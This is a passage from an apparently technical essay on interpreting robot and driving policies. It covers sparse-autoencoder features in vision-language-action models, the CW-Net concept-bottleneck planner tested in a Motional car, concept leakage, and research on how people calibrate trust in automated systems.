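Steering with a probe and patching need somebody to pick a property or a pair of tasks beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find features that nobody has specified. It is needed because a network can represent more quantities than a vector has numbers, by spreading each quantity over many of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that, as a result, no single number in a layer's output has a meaning that a person could name.

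The autoencoder is a second network, trained on recorded activity from the first. It converts an activation vector *x* into a list of feature strengths *z* and then rebuilds the vector:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negative ones. Training makes the rebuilt $\hat x$ as close to *x* as possible. Because only a few features may be active at once, each tends to stand for something specific. An investigator then names a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active. This shows only what the network carries. To find out whether the policy uses the feature, the investigator has to switch it off or strengthen it and see what the robot does.

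In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in π0.5 and OpenVLA. In π0.5's backbone, they allowed 100 of 2,048 features to be active at a time. They inspected a random sample of 120 features from the two models and judged 95 interpretable, meaning that each feature's activity consistently matched a recognisable event or visual state.

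Their main question was whether a feature responds to a kind of event, such as grasping, or to one particular episode or scene. They called the first kind general and the second memorised. After labelling 15 features of each kind by hand, they fitted a formula to sort the rest. For policies trained on LIBERO, it is

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r)$$

Here *o* is how many times the feature switches on per episode, *c* is the share of episodes in which it appears, *a* is its average peak strength, and *r* is the length of each burst as a share of the episode. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

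By this formula, 97% of features across four layers of π0.5's backbone were memorised after training on LIBERO, 89% after training on the more varied DROID data, and over 99% in OpenVLA. Swann and colleagues advise comparing these shares with each other rather than reading them as absolute. One reason for caution is that the formula could count a feature as memorised if it marks an event that happens exactly once in nearly every episode. For example, a feature that appears in 99% of episodes, with a peak strength of 0.5 and bursts a tenth of an episode long, gets a probability of 0.83 if it switches on twice per episode but 0.42 if it switches on once. One of the clearest general features Swann and colleagues found, which marks the approach to the final goal, scored only 0.58.

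The shares also count every feature equally, however often or strongly it is active, so they do not mean that 97% of π0.5's behaviour is memorised. Still, the difference between LIBERO and DROID fits the earlier finding that varied training data makes shortcuts less useful.

Swann and colleagues then strengthened two general features. One is normally active when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. Strengthening it made the arm go to the object and hover there without picking it up. The other is active while the arm carries an object to its destination. Strengthening it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way. Each feature had the same effect in all three tasks where they tried it, which suggests that the features' names were roughly right.

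Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, chose their features more automatically. A program picked out key moments from the gripper's path and grouped similar ones into events, such as a contact or a release. It then scored every feature by how sharply its activity changed at those events. Finally, the researchers silenced the top-scoring features one at a time.

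In OpenVLA, silencing a top-scoring feature lowered the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%, whereas silencing a randomly chosen one made almost no difference. In π0.5's backbone, silencing any single feature lowered success by less than three percentage points. In π0.5's action expert, silencing a highly ranked feature usually cut success from 96% to nearly zero. The policy clearly uses these features, but because silencing almost any of them causes a general collapse, the test shows little about what each one does.

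### Limits of a feature list

People name a feature by looking at a sample of moments and guessing what it represents. Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear, even with descriptions of the events attached. In one of their tests, they strengthened a feature they had chosen at random, not for any known link to height. This made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and it still succeeded in all 30 runs.

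Feature names are especially unreliable when two properties always occur together. Grant and colleagues argue that strengthening a single feature cannot show whether a policy responds to an object or to the object's usual place, because the two vary together in every feature the autoencoder learns. An autoencoder trained on the pottery arm's activity in the old workshop would have the same problem. It might well learn one feature for cracked cups on blue trays, and if an investigator named that feature "crack", every recording would fit the name.

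Inserting an autoencoder can also break the policy. Jin and colleagues replaced only the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. π0.5 still succeeded in over 95% of runs, but OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to between 0% and 35%, depending on the layer, even though the reconstructions captured at least 91% of the variation in the activity. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors build up as the robot moves. To avoid this, when Jin and colleagues silenced a feature, they kept the original activity and added only the change that silencing caused, which preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

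The list of features omits whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. *RAVEL* (2024), which evaluated such methods on language models, notes that converting activity into features and back is lossless only if the reconstruction is perfect. The list also depends on how the investigator made it. Häon and colleagues avoided autoencoders partly because the results vary with the dataset, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder that works well may still not produce reproducible features.

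A robot may also rely on a concept even when silencing a feature for it has no effect. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, silencing a single feature changed nothing in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the policy. They attribute this to concepts being spread over several features, so that the others make up for the missing one. If an investigator finds a feature for the crack in the pottery arm's network but none for the tray, the arm may still be using the tray. The investigator can find out by swapping the tray.

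## Making a self-driving car decide through named concepts

Engineers can choose named concepts first and build a network that can only make decisions through them, instead of splitting a finished network's activity into features and then working out what each one means. The self-driving company Motional and researchers at MIT did this with a real car.

### Concept bottlenecks and faithful explanations

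A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts through which a network's decision must pass. Researchers had built such models for particular applications by 2009, but neural networks without a bottleneck soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) brought the idea into modern networks. An encoder *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept scores $\hat c$, and a head *f* turns that list, and nothing else, into the decision $\hat y$:

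$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

In a pottery arm built this way, the encoder might give each cup a score between 0 and 1 for "cracked" and another for "chipped rim", and the head would use those two scores to keep or discard the cup. If the arm misses a crack, an inspector can set the "cracked" score to 1, and the head then recomputes the decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that such corrections, known as interventions, substantially improve accuracy. If the head also received the image, the inspector could no longer change one concept in isolation, because the head would still get information about the crack from the image.

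A faithful explanation names what produced the decision. Saliency maps and probes need separate evidence that the network works the way they suggest. In a bottleneck, the head computes the decision from the concept scores, so at least one of those scores must have made the difference. But the design alone doesn't show which score it was or what that score responds to. "The arm discarded this cup because it was cracked" is faithful only if the "cracked" score made the difference and that score responds to cracks.

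### A planner with a concept layer

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. *Nature* published a later version, with different user studies, on 2 September 2026.

CW-Net fits into a car's planner. In this car, a generator proposes candidate paths, a learned network gives each one a reward, and the car follows the path with the highest reward. Let $h_j$ be the network's internal activity for candidate *j*. The original planner has a final layer that turns $h_j$ directly into a reward. CW-Net replaces that layer with a concept layer and a new scoring step. In outline:

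$$\hat c_j = \sigma(W h_j), \qquad r_j = f(\hat c_j), \qquad j^\star = \arg\max_j\, r_j$$

The weights *W* and the function σ turn the activity into scores between 0 and 1 for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The scoring step *f* computes the reward $r_j$ from those scores alone, and the car takes path $j^\star$. Each candidate path has its own concept scores, because *f* would give two paths with identical scores the same reward.

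The rest of the planner stays frozen, which means that training doesn't change it. Training adjusts the concept layer and the scoring step together, on a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{drive}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$$

The first part is small when CW-Net prefers the same paths as the original planner. The second is small when the concept scores match the labels on the scene, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data consisted of 130 million driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

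Because the planner is frozen, the concept layer can only detect concepts that the planner's activity already contains information about. If the planner receives no direct information about cyclists, training the concept layer can't produce a reliable cyclist score unless something else in the input indicates that a cyclist is present.

The extra layer seems to affect driving ability only slightly. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, puts the difference between CW-Net and leading planners at under 1% in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. In the 2024 version, CW-Net made the same choice as the original planner 94 to 95% of the time. The remaining choices could still matter, since an average over many ordinary moments can hide an important change in a rare one. CW-Net is also only a close copy of the original planner, so an engineer using it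 to explain why the original braked has to check that CW-Net would have braked too.

### Three stops on the road

The researchers put CW-Net in a Motional test car with a safety driver at the wheel, ready to take over. They used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so its mistakes are poor evidence of how the company's current cars drive.

In one test the car stopped near some parked vehicles. The driver thought a drop-off zone was the cause, but the concept display indicated the vehicles. According to a footnote in the 2024 version, this test used a parallel variant of CW-Net, whose concept scores appear on the display without influencing the car. The concept layer in this variant is a probe. Its scores may have accurately reflected the planner's activity, but the driver could not conclude from the design alone that the concept caused the stop.

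In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped again. This counterfactual test rules out the cone as a necessary cause. Tomov goes further and concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data.

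In the third test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The driver became more careful after noticing that the display gave the cyclist concept a low score. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, later analysis showed that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner did not take cyclists as an input. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate rule-based backup had braked the car.

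### What the display did for observers

Kenny and colleagues also tested the explanations on people online. In the 2024 version, which had 120 participants, the explanations reduced agreement with the wrong account of the car's behaviour. The average agreement rating was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them.

The *Nature* version includes two online studies. According to The Rundown, one had nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and the other included 99 people in its analysis. The larger study compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Participants given the explanations were better at predicting the car's behaviour, including in surprising situations in the larger study.

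The comparison with speed and steering is useful because any extra information on the screen might help people predict better. But speed and steering describe what the car is doing, while "approaching stopped vehicle" also describes the road ahead. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from learning about the scene rather than the planner. The recordings from public roads can't settle this because a person was driving, so the concept scores did not produce the car's movements. Any benefit participants got from the concepts there did not depend on the concepts controlling a car.

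The researchers dropped a more troubling case, in which the car braked and the display offered a concept as the explanation, but the real cause was the generator that proposes the candidate paths. The scoring step can only choose among the paths it receives, so if every candidate involves braking, the car brakes whatever the concept scores are. The wrong explanation still swayed participants. People in these studies evidently could not tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one by looking at it. The gains in the other cases therefore depend on the researchers having found the true cause by other means and kept only the cases where the display matched it.

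### What a concept score responds to

The 2024 version also reports how well the concept scores match the labelled scenes. The layer flagged a concept in 77% of the scenes that contained it (recall), but the concept was present in only 23% of the scenes where the layer flagged it (precision). Precision for bicycles was 0.00.

Precision is low partly because the concepts are rare. Suppose a concept is present in 100 scenes out of 10,000. With a recall of 77%, the layer flags 77 of them. If it also flags 258 of the other 9,900 scenes, a false alarm rate of only 2.6%, precision is 77 out of 335, or 23%. The layer would classify 97% of scenes correctly, but a driver who saw the concept light up would be misled about three times in four. These figures are hard to reconcile with MIT News's statement that the large dataset made the concepts accurate in a wide range of settings. The Rundown notes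 that the published version's supplementary results also contain classification errors.

A false alarm may occur because the planner's activity is the same as it would be with a stopped vehicle ahead, so the score correctly reveals the planner's mistake. It may also occur because the score responds to something else, such as a kerb or a parked trailer, so the label is wrong. Tomov's reading of the cone test assumes the first explanation. Removing the cone doesn't show which explanation is right, because the car would brake again either way.

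The engineers could learn more by using the bottleneck as intended, forcing the "approaching stopped vehicle" score to zero for every candidate path to see whether the car drives on. If it did, the score would be controlling the stop, but the engineers still wouldn't know what it measures. To find out, they would have to change the scene by placing real stopped vehicles at different distances and removing other objects one by one, and see which changes affect the score.

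The cyclist's low score is also ambiguous. A precision of zero would be expected if the planner receives no information about cyclists, because the frozen layers then contain nothing about them for the concept layer to read. But a detector that never works gives a low or meaningless score whatever the planner does, so the display might have looked the same if the planner had been avoiding cyclists in a way the concept layer missed. The later analysis established why the driver's caution was justified.

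The display may also draw attention to the wrong concept even when all the labels are right. Suppose the reward is minus the stopped-vehicle score, minus five times the cyclist score. Driving on scores 0.9 for the vehicle and 0.3 for the cyclist, giving a reward of −2.4. Braking scores 0.9 and 0.1, giving a reward of −1.4, so the car brakes. The stopped-vehicle score is much higher than the cyclist score, but it is the same for both paths, so only the cyclist score affects the choice. An explanation of the choice would have to report how the scores differ between the chosen path and the others, weighted by their influence on the reward.

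There is much less doubt about what the labels mean in the Pong agents of Delfosse and colleagues, because fixed functions compute the relations between objects. CW-Net learns its concepts through training, so a concept can come to include more than its name suggests.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. The head can then use that information, but a person reading the score cannot see it.

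Suppose the pottery arm has a bottleneck with a single concept, "cracked". Of 100 cups, 30 are cracked, 20 are intact but badly glazed, and 50 are sound. The arm should discard the cracked and badly glazed cups. The encoder learns to score cracked cups 0.9, badly glazed cups 0.3 and sound cups 0.1, and the head learns to discard anything above 0.2. The arm gets all 100 cups right. Rounding the scores to yes or no also gives the right answer about cracks for every cup. But a head that received only the correct yes or no for cracks could get at most 80 cups right, because it couldn't tell a badly glazed cup from a sound one.

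*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses that surplus as a measure of leakage:

$$\Lambda = \max(\mathrm{ACC}_f - \mathrm{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\, 0)$$

Here $\mathrm{ACC}_f$ is the network's accuracy with its own concept scores, and $\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{optimal}}$ is the best possible accuracy with the true concepts. For the arm, Λ is 20 percentage points. Leakage also spoils interventions. Suppose an inspector sees a crack score of 0.3 on a badly glazed cup, knows that the cup isn't cracked, and sets the score to 0. The correction is accurate, but it makes the arm keep a cup that it was about to discard.

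Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. With $C_i$ for the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ for its score and *Y* for the right decision, the two conditions are

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

where *I* is mutual information, as in the two-lab example. The arm's "cracked" score carries one full bit about whether to discard a cup, while the crack itself carries only 0.40 bits.

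Training favours leakage for the same reason that it favours shortcuts: the extra information lowers the loss. Parisini and colleagues showed this with two yes-or-no concepts and a task whose answer was "yes" if either concept was present. They trained the encoder and head jointly, on a weighted sum of a task loss and a concept loss like the one for CW-Net. With a weight of 1 on the concept loss, the score for the first concept already varied with the second concept and with the answer. With a weight of 0.01, that score resembled the answer more than the concept. There was no leakage when they trained the encoder and head separately and rounded each score to 0 or 1, because the encoder then gets no training signal from the task and a rounded score can only record yes or no.

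In a medical example from the same work, a network recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local tissue sample, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of those concepts. During training, the network can learn to encode signs of spread in its score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that score would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to aggressiveness.

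CW-Net has two of the properties that make leakage likely, since it trains its concept layer jointly with the scoring step and its scores are continuous. It also drives within 1% of the leading planners, which is surprising if it decides only through concepts and most of the concepts it flags aren't there. The false alarms may rarely affect the choice of path, or the scores may carry much more information about the road than their labels indicate. Engineers could test this by rounding every score to 0 or 1, or by replacing the scores with the correct labels, and measuring how the driving changes. If correct labels made the car drive worse, leakage would be the obvious explanation.

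*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a leaky score can't be interpreted as the probability that the concept is present. The CW-Net display showed probabilities, so a driver who sees 0.3 for "close to cyclist" will naturally take it to mean a 30% chance that a cyclist is close. But the head may be using the difference between 0.2 and 0.3 to encode the curve of the road.

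Rounding the scores would limit how much extra information they could carry, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes it as an ad hoc remedy. It would also reduce accuracy. The pottery arm would get 80 cups right instead of 100, and a car might lose information it needs to drive safely. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, therefore rejects the view that all leakage is bad. A concept list is complete only if the input adds no information about the right decision once the concepts are known. Real lists almost never meet that condition, because labels are expensive and nobody can think of every relevant concept in advance. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the network still responds properly to corrections, and training can encourage this by also penalising wrong decisions when all the concepts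 have their true values. A leak-free network with an incomplete list, Espinosa Zarlenga adds, can't fully explain its decisions either.

This is a convincing argument about accuracy, because a short list of phrases can't hold everything a car needs to know about a junction. But Tomov makes a stronger claim for CW-Net, that a given concept triggered the car's braking. If there is leakage, benign or otherwise, we can only say that a number labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" triggered it.

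Rounding also doesn't fix an encoder that learned the wrong thing. In the old workshop, where cracked cups always came on blue trays, an encoder could learn to output "cracked" whenever the tray was blue. Its score would be 0 or 1, it would make no mistakes there, and neither formula would show any leakage. When a cracked cup first came on a white tray, the arm would keep the cup and display "not cracked". Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier work that used saliency maps and found that encoders with high concept accuracy did not rely only on the parts of the image that belonged to the concept.

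### The stop that looked right

The experimental car stopped for the cyclist every time, so anyone who judged it by that behaviour would have passed it. The swap test would also have shown that the car as a whole uses the cyclist, because the backup brakes when the cyclist is there and has no reason to brake otherwise. The same test on the planner alone shows that it doesn't use the cyclist, because its chosen path doesn't depend on a cyclist it never receives. Both results are correct because they concern different parts of the car, but a person watching from outside can test only the whole car.

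It matters which part is responsible because two working safeguards are far better than one. Suppose a sound planner and the backup would each miss one cyclist in 100, independently of each other. Together they would miss one in 10,000. If the planner ignores cyclists, the car misses one in 100, and an observer who watched 50 encounters would still have about a 60% chance of seeing no misses. A driver who relaxed more with every successful stop wouldn't know that only the backup was working. The backup also acts late, since MIT News describes it as taking over when the car gets too close.

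Engineers could have found this fault without named concepts, by recording the path the planner chose and every time the backup overrode it. A path that runs through a cyclist is wrong whatever the concept scores are. The display's advantage is that it gives the driver a hint before the backup has to act, and in this case the hint made the driver more careful. It is unknown whether such a hint would usually arrive in time. According to the project's page, as reported by The Rundown, CW-Net is a proof of concept tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner, and drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

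## Why mismatched features make trust hard to calibrate

The safety driver in the Motional car had to judge from moment to moment whether to let the planner drive. Anyone who works beside a robot makes similar judgements, usually without a display of concepts to help. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, explain these judgements largely through trust.

### Trust, reliance and liking

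Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on an aid because the task looks hard. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that they sometimes accept an aid's advice on difficult cases even when they would judge better alone.

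A pleasant manner can raise trust without making a robot better at its job. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved puzzles with a small autonomous mobile robot. One version of its software offered encouragement and help when it inferred that a person was frustrated, while the other gave little beyond direct answers. People reported more trust in the encouraging version, but their accuracy on the puzzles did not reliably differ between versions. This was a small pilot study that did not assign people to versions fully at random, so the result is only suggestive.

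Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

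Trust can match a machine's average ability and still be wrong in most situations. Lee and See therefore also consider the specificity of trust, meaning how closely it follows the machine's ability at a particular function or moment. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, give the example of a car trained on plenty of highway driving but little city driving. Suppose the car needs help in 1% of highway situations and 10% of city situations, and meets equal numbers of each. A driver who expects it to need help 5.5% of the time in both settings is right on average, but trusts it too little on the highway and too much in the city.

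Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust: how well the machine has performed, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. People who have only one kind tend to infer the others. The features a robot uses are part of its process, which users can rarely observe, so they infer it from performance. After 1,000 correct decisions, the pottery supervisor concludes that the arm looks for cracks, and she uses that conclusion to predict how it will behave when the trays change.

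### How a mismatch spoils prediction

People can't watch a robot in every situation it will meet, so they predict its behaviour in new situations from its behaviour in similar ones. They judge similarity by the features they consider relevant, but the robot's behaviour depends on the features it uses. If the two sets of features differ, people will expect the robot to succeed in some situations where it fails, and they can't identify those situations from its average success rate.

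Let *h* stand for what a person attends to and *v* for a feature that affects the robot but that she ignores. The best estimate she can make of the chance of failure is

$$P(\text{fail}\mid h) = \sum_v P(\text{fail}\mid h,v)\,P(v\mid h)$$

After the pottery reorganised, tray colour was unrelated to cracks, and the arm that used only the tray was wrong half the time. For a supervisor who looks only at the cups, the formula gives a 50% chance of error whether a cup is cracked or sound. The mistakes seem random to her however long she watches, but she could predict them all if she also looked at the trays.

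This argument depends on people generalising along features they consider relevant and machines failing along others. There is evidence for both, although most of the studies of people involve chatbots or simple decision aids.

### How people generalise

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising about language models. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

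For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, but the changes they did make followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT to predict from the text of the two questions whether a person would revise the estimate, and it scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple formula that used only whether the earlier answer was right and whether the two questions came from the same task scored 0.69. People were evidently responding to more specific similarities between the questions than a shared subject.

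People judge how well an AI will do partly by how hard the task is for humans. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which ChatGPT's success on mathematics problems was unrelated to how hard people find them, yet participants relied heavily on human difficulty to predict it. One of the researchers said on the podcast Colloquy that participants overestimated the AI on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. The mistaken belief persisted even after they had seen many results. Comparable evidence for robots is scarce, but the safety driver who blamed a traffic cone for the car's stops similarly inferred the cause from what would matter to a person.

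### Where machines fail instead

Robots often generalise in ways their users would not expect. π0.5, for instance, worked well with reworded instructions and altered objects but usually failed when objects had swapped places. Someone who saw it handle new wording and new colours would probably expect it to handle a bowl on the other side of the table.

Language models behave similarly. In one of Vafa and colleagues' cases, Llama-2 correctly tracked the positions of three people in a football match after they traded places, then failed an almost identical problem. People who saw the correct answer had raised their estimate of the chance that it would solve the second problem.

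A more capable model can therefore do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly works out that the first model can do only arithmetic, uses it only for that, and always gets right answers. She assumes that the second model can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers are wrong.

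To see whether real models have this problem, they scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, *b* is how likely the person thinks a correct answer is, and α is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. It makes sense to use the model when *b* is at least 50% if α is 1, and at least 99% if α is 99. The averaged scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had the highest score of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379).

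The ranking at α = 99% is weak evidence because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, but the level of the scores is informative. When α is that large, the score is roughly how much people doubted the model, on average, on the questions it got wrong. A score of 0.38 means that people gave a model about a 60% chance on questions it went on to fail. Vafa and colleagues estimated these beliefs with BERT rather than asking people about every question, and the estimates cover only beliefs formed after a single example of the model's work. The models are also old, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions, though that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to foresee.

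### Learning where a machine fails

People might correct their expectations if they work with a machine for long enough. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with an assembly-line game, with 25 online workers in each version. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Workers who accepted its judgement earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting paid off on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning where Marvin failed.

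In one version, Marvin failed only on small circles. One worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to overrule it on those too, and then made a mistake on a red one again. The worker took about 45 rounds to learn that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. So people can learn an arbitrary pattern of failure, provided they can see the features involved. They earned less when the pattern was more complicated, such as red squares and small circles, and generally also when the objects had more features.

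Workers also coped when Marvin failed on most but not all of the objects that fitted the pattern, though they took longer. They did badly when it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the others, and the share who made the best choice stayed near 50% throughout. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting Marvin's judgement on an object outside the pattern was worth only 1 cent on average in that condition, so workers lost little by being needlessly cautious.

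Bansal and colleagues list mismatched representations as one cause of such noise. Cases that differ for the machine can look identical to the person, who then can't tell why it fails on some of them. The supervisor is in this position when she ignores the trays, and she would be worse off if the arm responded to something she couldn't see, like a slight tilt of its camera.

Knowing when an AI fails helps even if the pattern is bizarre. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers planted hidden failures in AIs for a strategy game. One stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood their AI better knew when to switch it on and could work around its flaws, for example by drawing enemies out of that corner.

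A robot's pattern of failures is harder to learn in real use than in these games. Marvin's workers found out after every round whether it had been right, whereas a supervisor may hear about a missed crack only when a customer's cup leaks. The pattern also takes longer to learn when the robot is more reliable, because people learn it mainly by seeing failures. A robot that fails 5% of the time fails about twice in 45 situations.

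### When a machine fails at something easy

A mismatch can also make people trust a machine too little. In two older experiments, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. Those whose aid made mistakes on easy cases trusted it less on difficult cases, and disagreed with it more, than those whose aid made mistakes only on difficult cases. They also performed worse overall. They seem to have reasoned that an aid that gets easy cases wrong can't be trusted with difficult ones, which is usually true of a human colleague.

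A larger recent experiment didn't find this effect on reliance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 cents or more, so a small effect remains possible.

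Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care about being able to tell where a tool works, and that failures confined to the simplest diagrams are about as easy to notice as failures confined to the most complex ones. The example of calculators supports this, since they are nothing like people but everyone knows what they can do. On this account, an unexpected feature harms trust mainly when it is hard to discover.

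In the same experiment, raising the tool's failure rate from one in ten to five in ten should have lowered the value of using it by up to 20 cents, but the average bid fell only from 27 cents to 21. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, because a large change in reliability produced a small change in trust.

People's starting assumptions make trust even harder to calibrate. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* reports that people commonly assume a machine is perfect until they have seen it work. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures changed trust more than its correct recommendations did. Trust in a fairly good robot may therefore swing from too high to too low without ever matching how well the robot handles a given situation.

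### Two robots with the same average

Suppose two robots each fail in 5% of situations, and a supervisor knows this. Robot A fails in dim light and on shiny objects, conditions she recognises as difficult, so she foresees 90% of its failures. Robot B fails when the background resembles a scene from its training, and she foresees 10% of them. She prevents every failure she foresees, and she steps in 600 times per 10,000 situations with either robot.

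| Per 10,000 situations | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures if nobody steps in | 500 | 500 |
| Failures she prevents | 450 | 50 |
| Failures left unhandled | 50 | 450 |
| Times she steps in needlessly | 150 | 550 |

Unhandled failures occur in 0.5% of situations with Robot A and 4.5% with Robot B. If she had stepped in at random 600 times, she would have prevented about 30 of Robot B's failures, so her experience has helped her very little. To leave as few unhandled failures as Robot A, Robot B would have to fail in only 0.56% of situations, about one-ninth as often as it does now.

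The comparison should include needless interventions because a supervisor who always stepped in could prevent every failure, but she might as well do the job herself. Bansal and colleagues similarly think developers should sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for failures that people can learn to predict.

### Lifts, medicines and track records

People ride in lifts without knowing how the brakes work, and they took aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. Their trust seems reasonable because lifts and aspirin have good records. It is therefore fair to ask why users of a robot with a good record should care which features it uses.

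A lift passenger only has to decide whether to ride, so the lift's average reliability is enough for her. A robot's supervisor has to decide case by case whether to step in, and she can't tell from the robot's average reliability which cases need her. For a robot that works alone behind a fence, as for the lift, average reliability may be all anyone needs to know.

Even then, a record supports trust only if the machine stays the same and the situations it meets stay like those in which it earned the record. A lift meets nearly the same situation on every trip, but a medicine may be taken by groups of patients who were not included in its trials, so its leaflet warns them. The pottery arm's 1,000 correct decisions were good evidence of how it would perform in the old workshop but poor evidence of how it would perform in any other. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which an update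 made an AI more accurate but made the person and the AI perform worse as a team, because the new version made mistakes where the person had learned to trust it.

Ruling out rarer failures also takes a longer record. If a machine fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once *n* reaches about 3/*p*. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.5% takes about 600. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials, which a new robot accumulates much more slowly than a city's lifts do.

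Finally, a robot's record shows how it would perform alone only if nobody had to step in, or if the record counts each intervention that prevented a failure as a failure. Robot A and its supervisor together fail in 0.5% of situations. If a manager sees only that figure and moves the supervisor to another job, failures will rise tenfold. The car that stopped for cyclists likewise had a clean record because of its backup.

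People who trust lifts also rely on others, such as inspectors, who know how they work. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. But when a robot has learned its own features, its engineers may know no more than its users about which ones it relies on, unless someone has run the tests described in earlier sections.

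### Explanations and trust

If people misjudge robots because they don't know what the robots respond to, explanations are an obvious remedy. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* cites numerous studies in which knowing a system's inner logic raised trust. Higher trust is an improvement only if trust was too low. Sanneman and Shah argue that trust should match what the robot can do, which means lowering trust in a robot that performs poorly.

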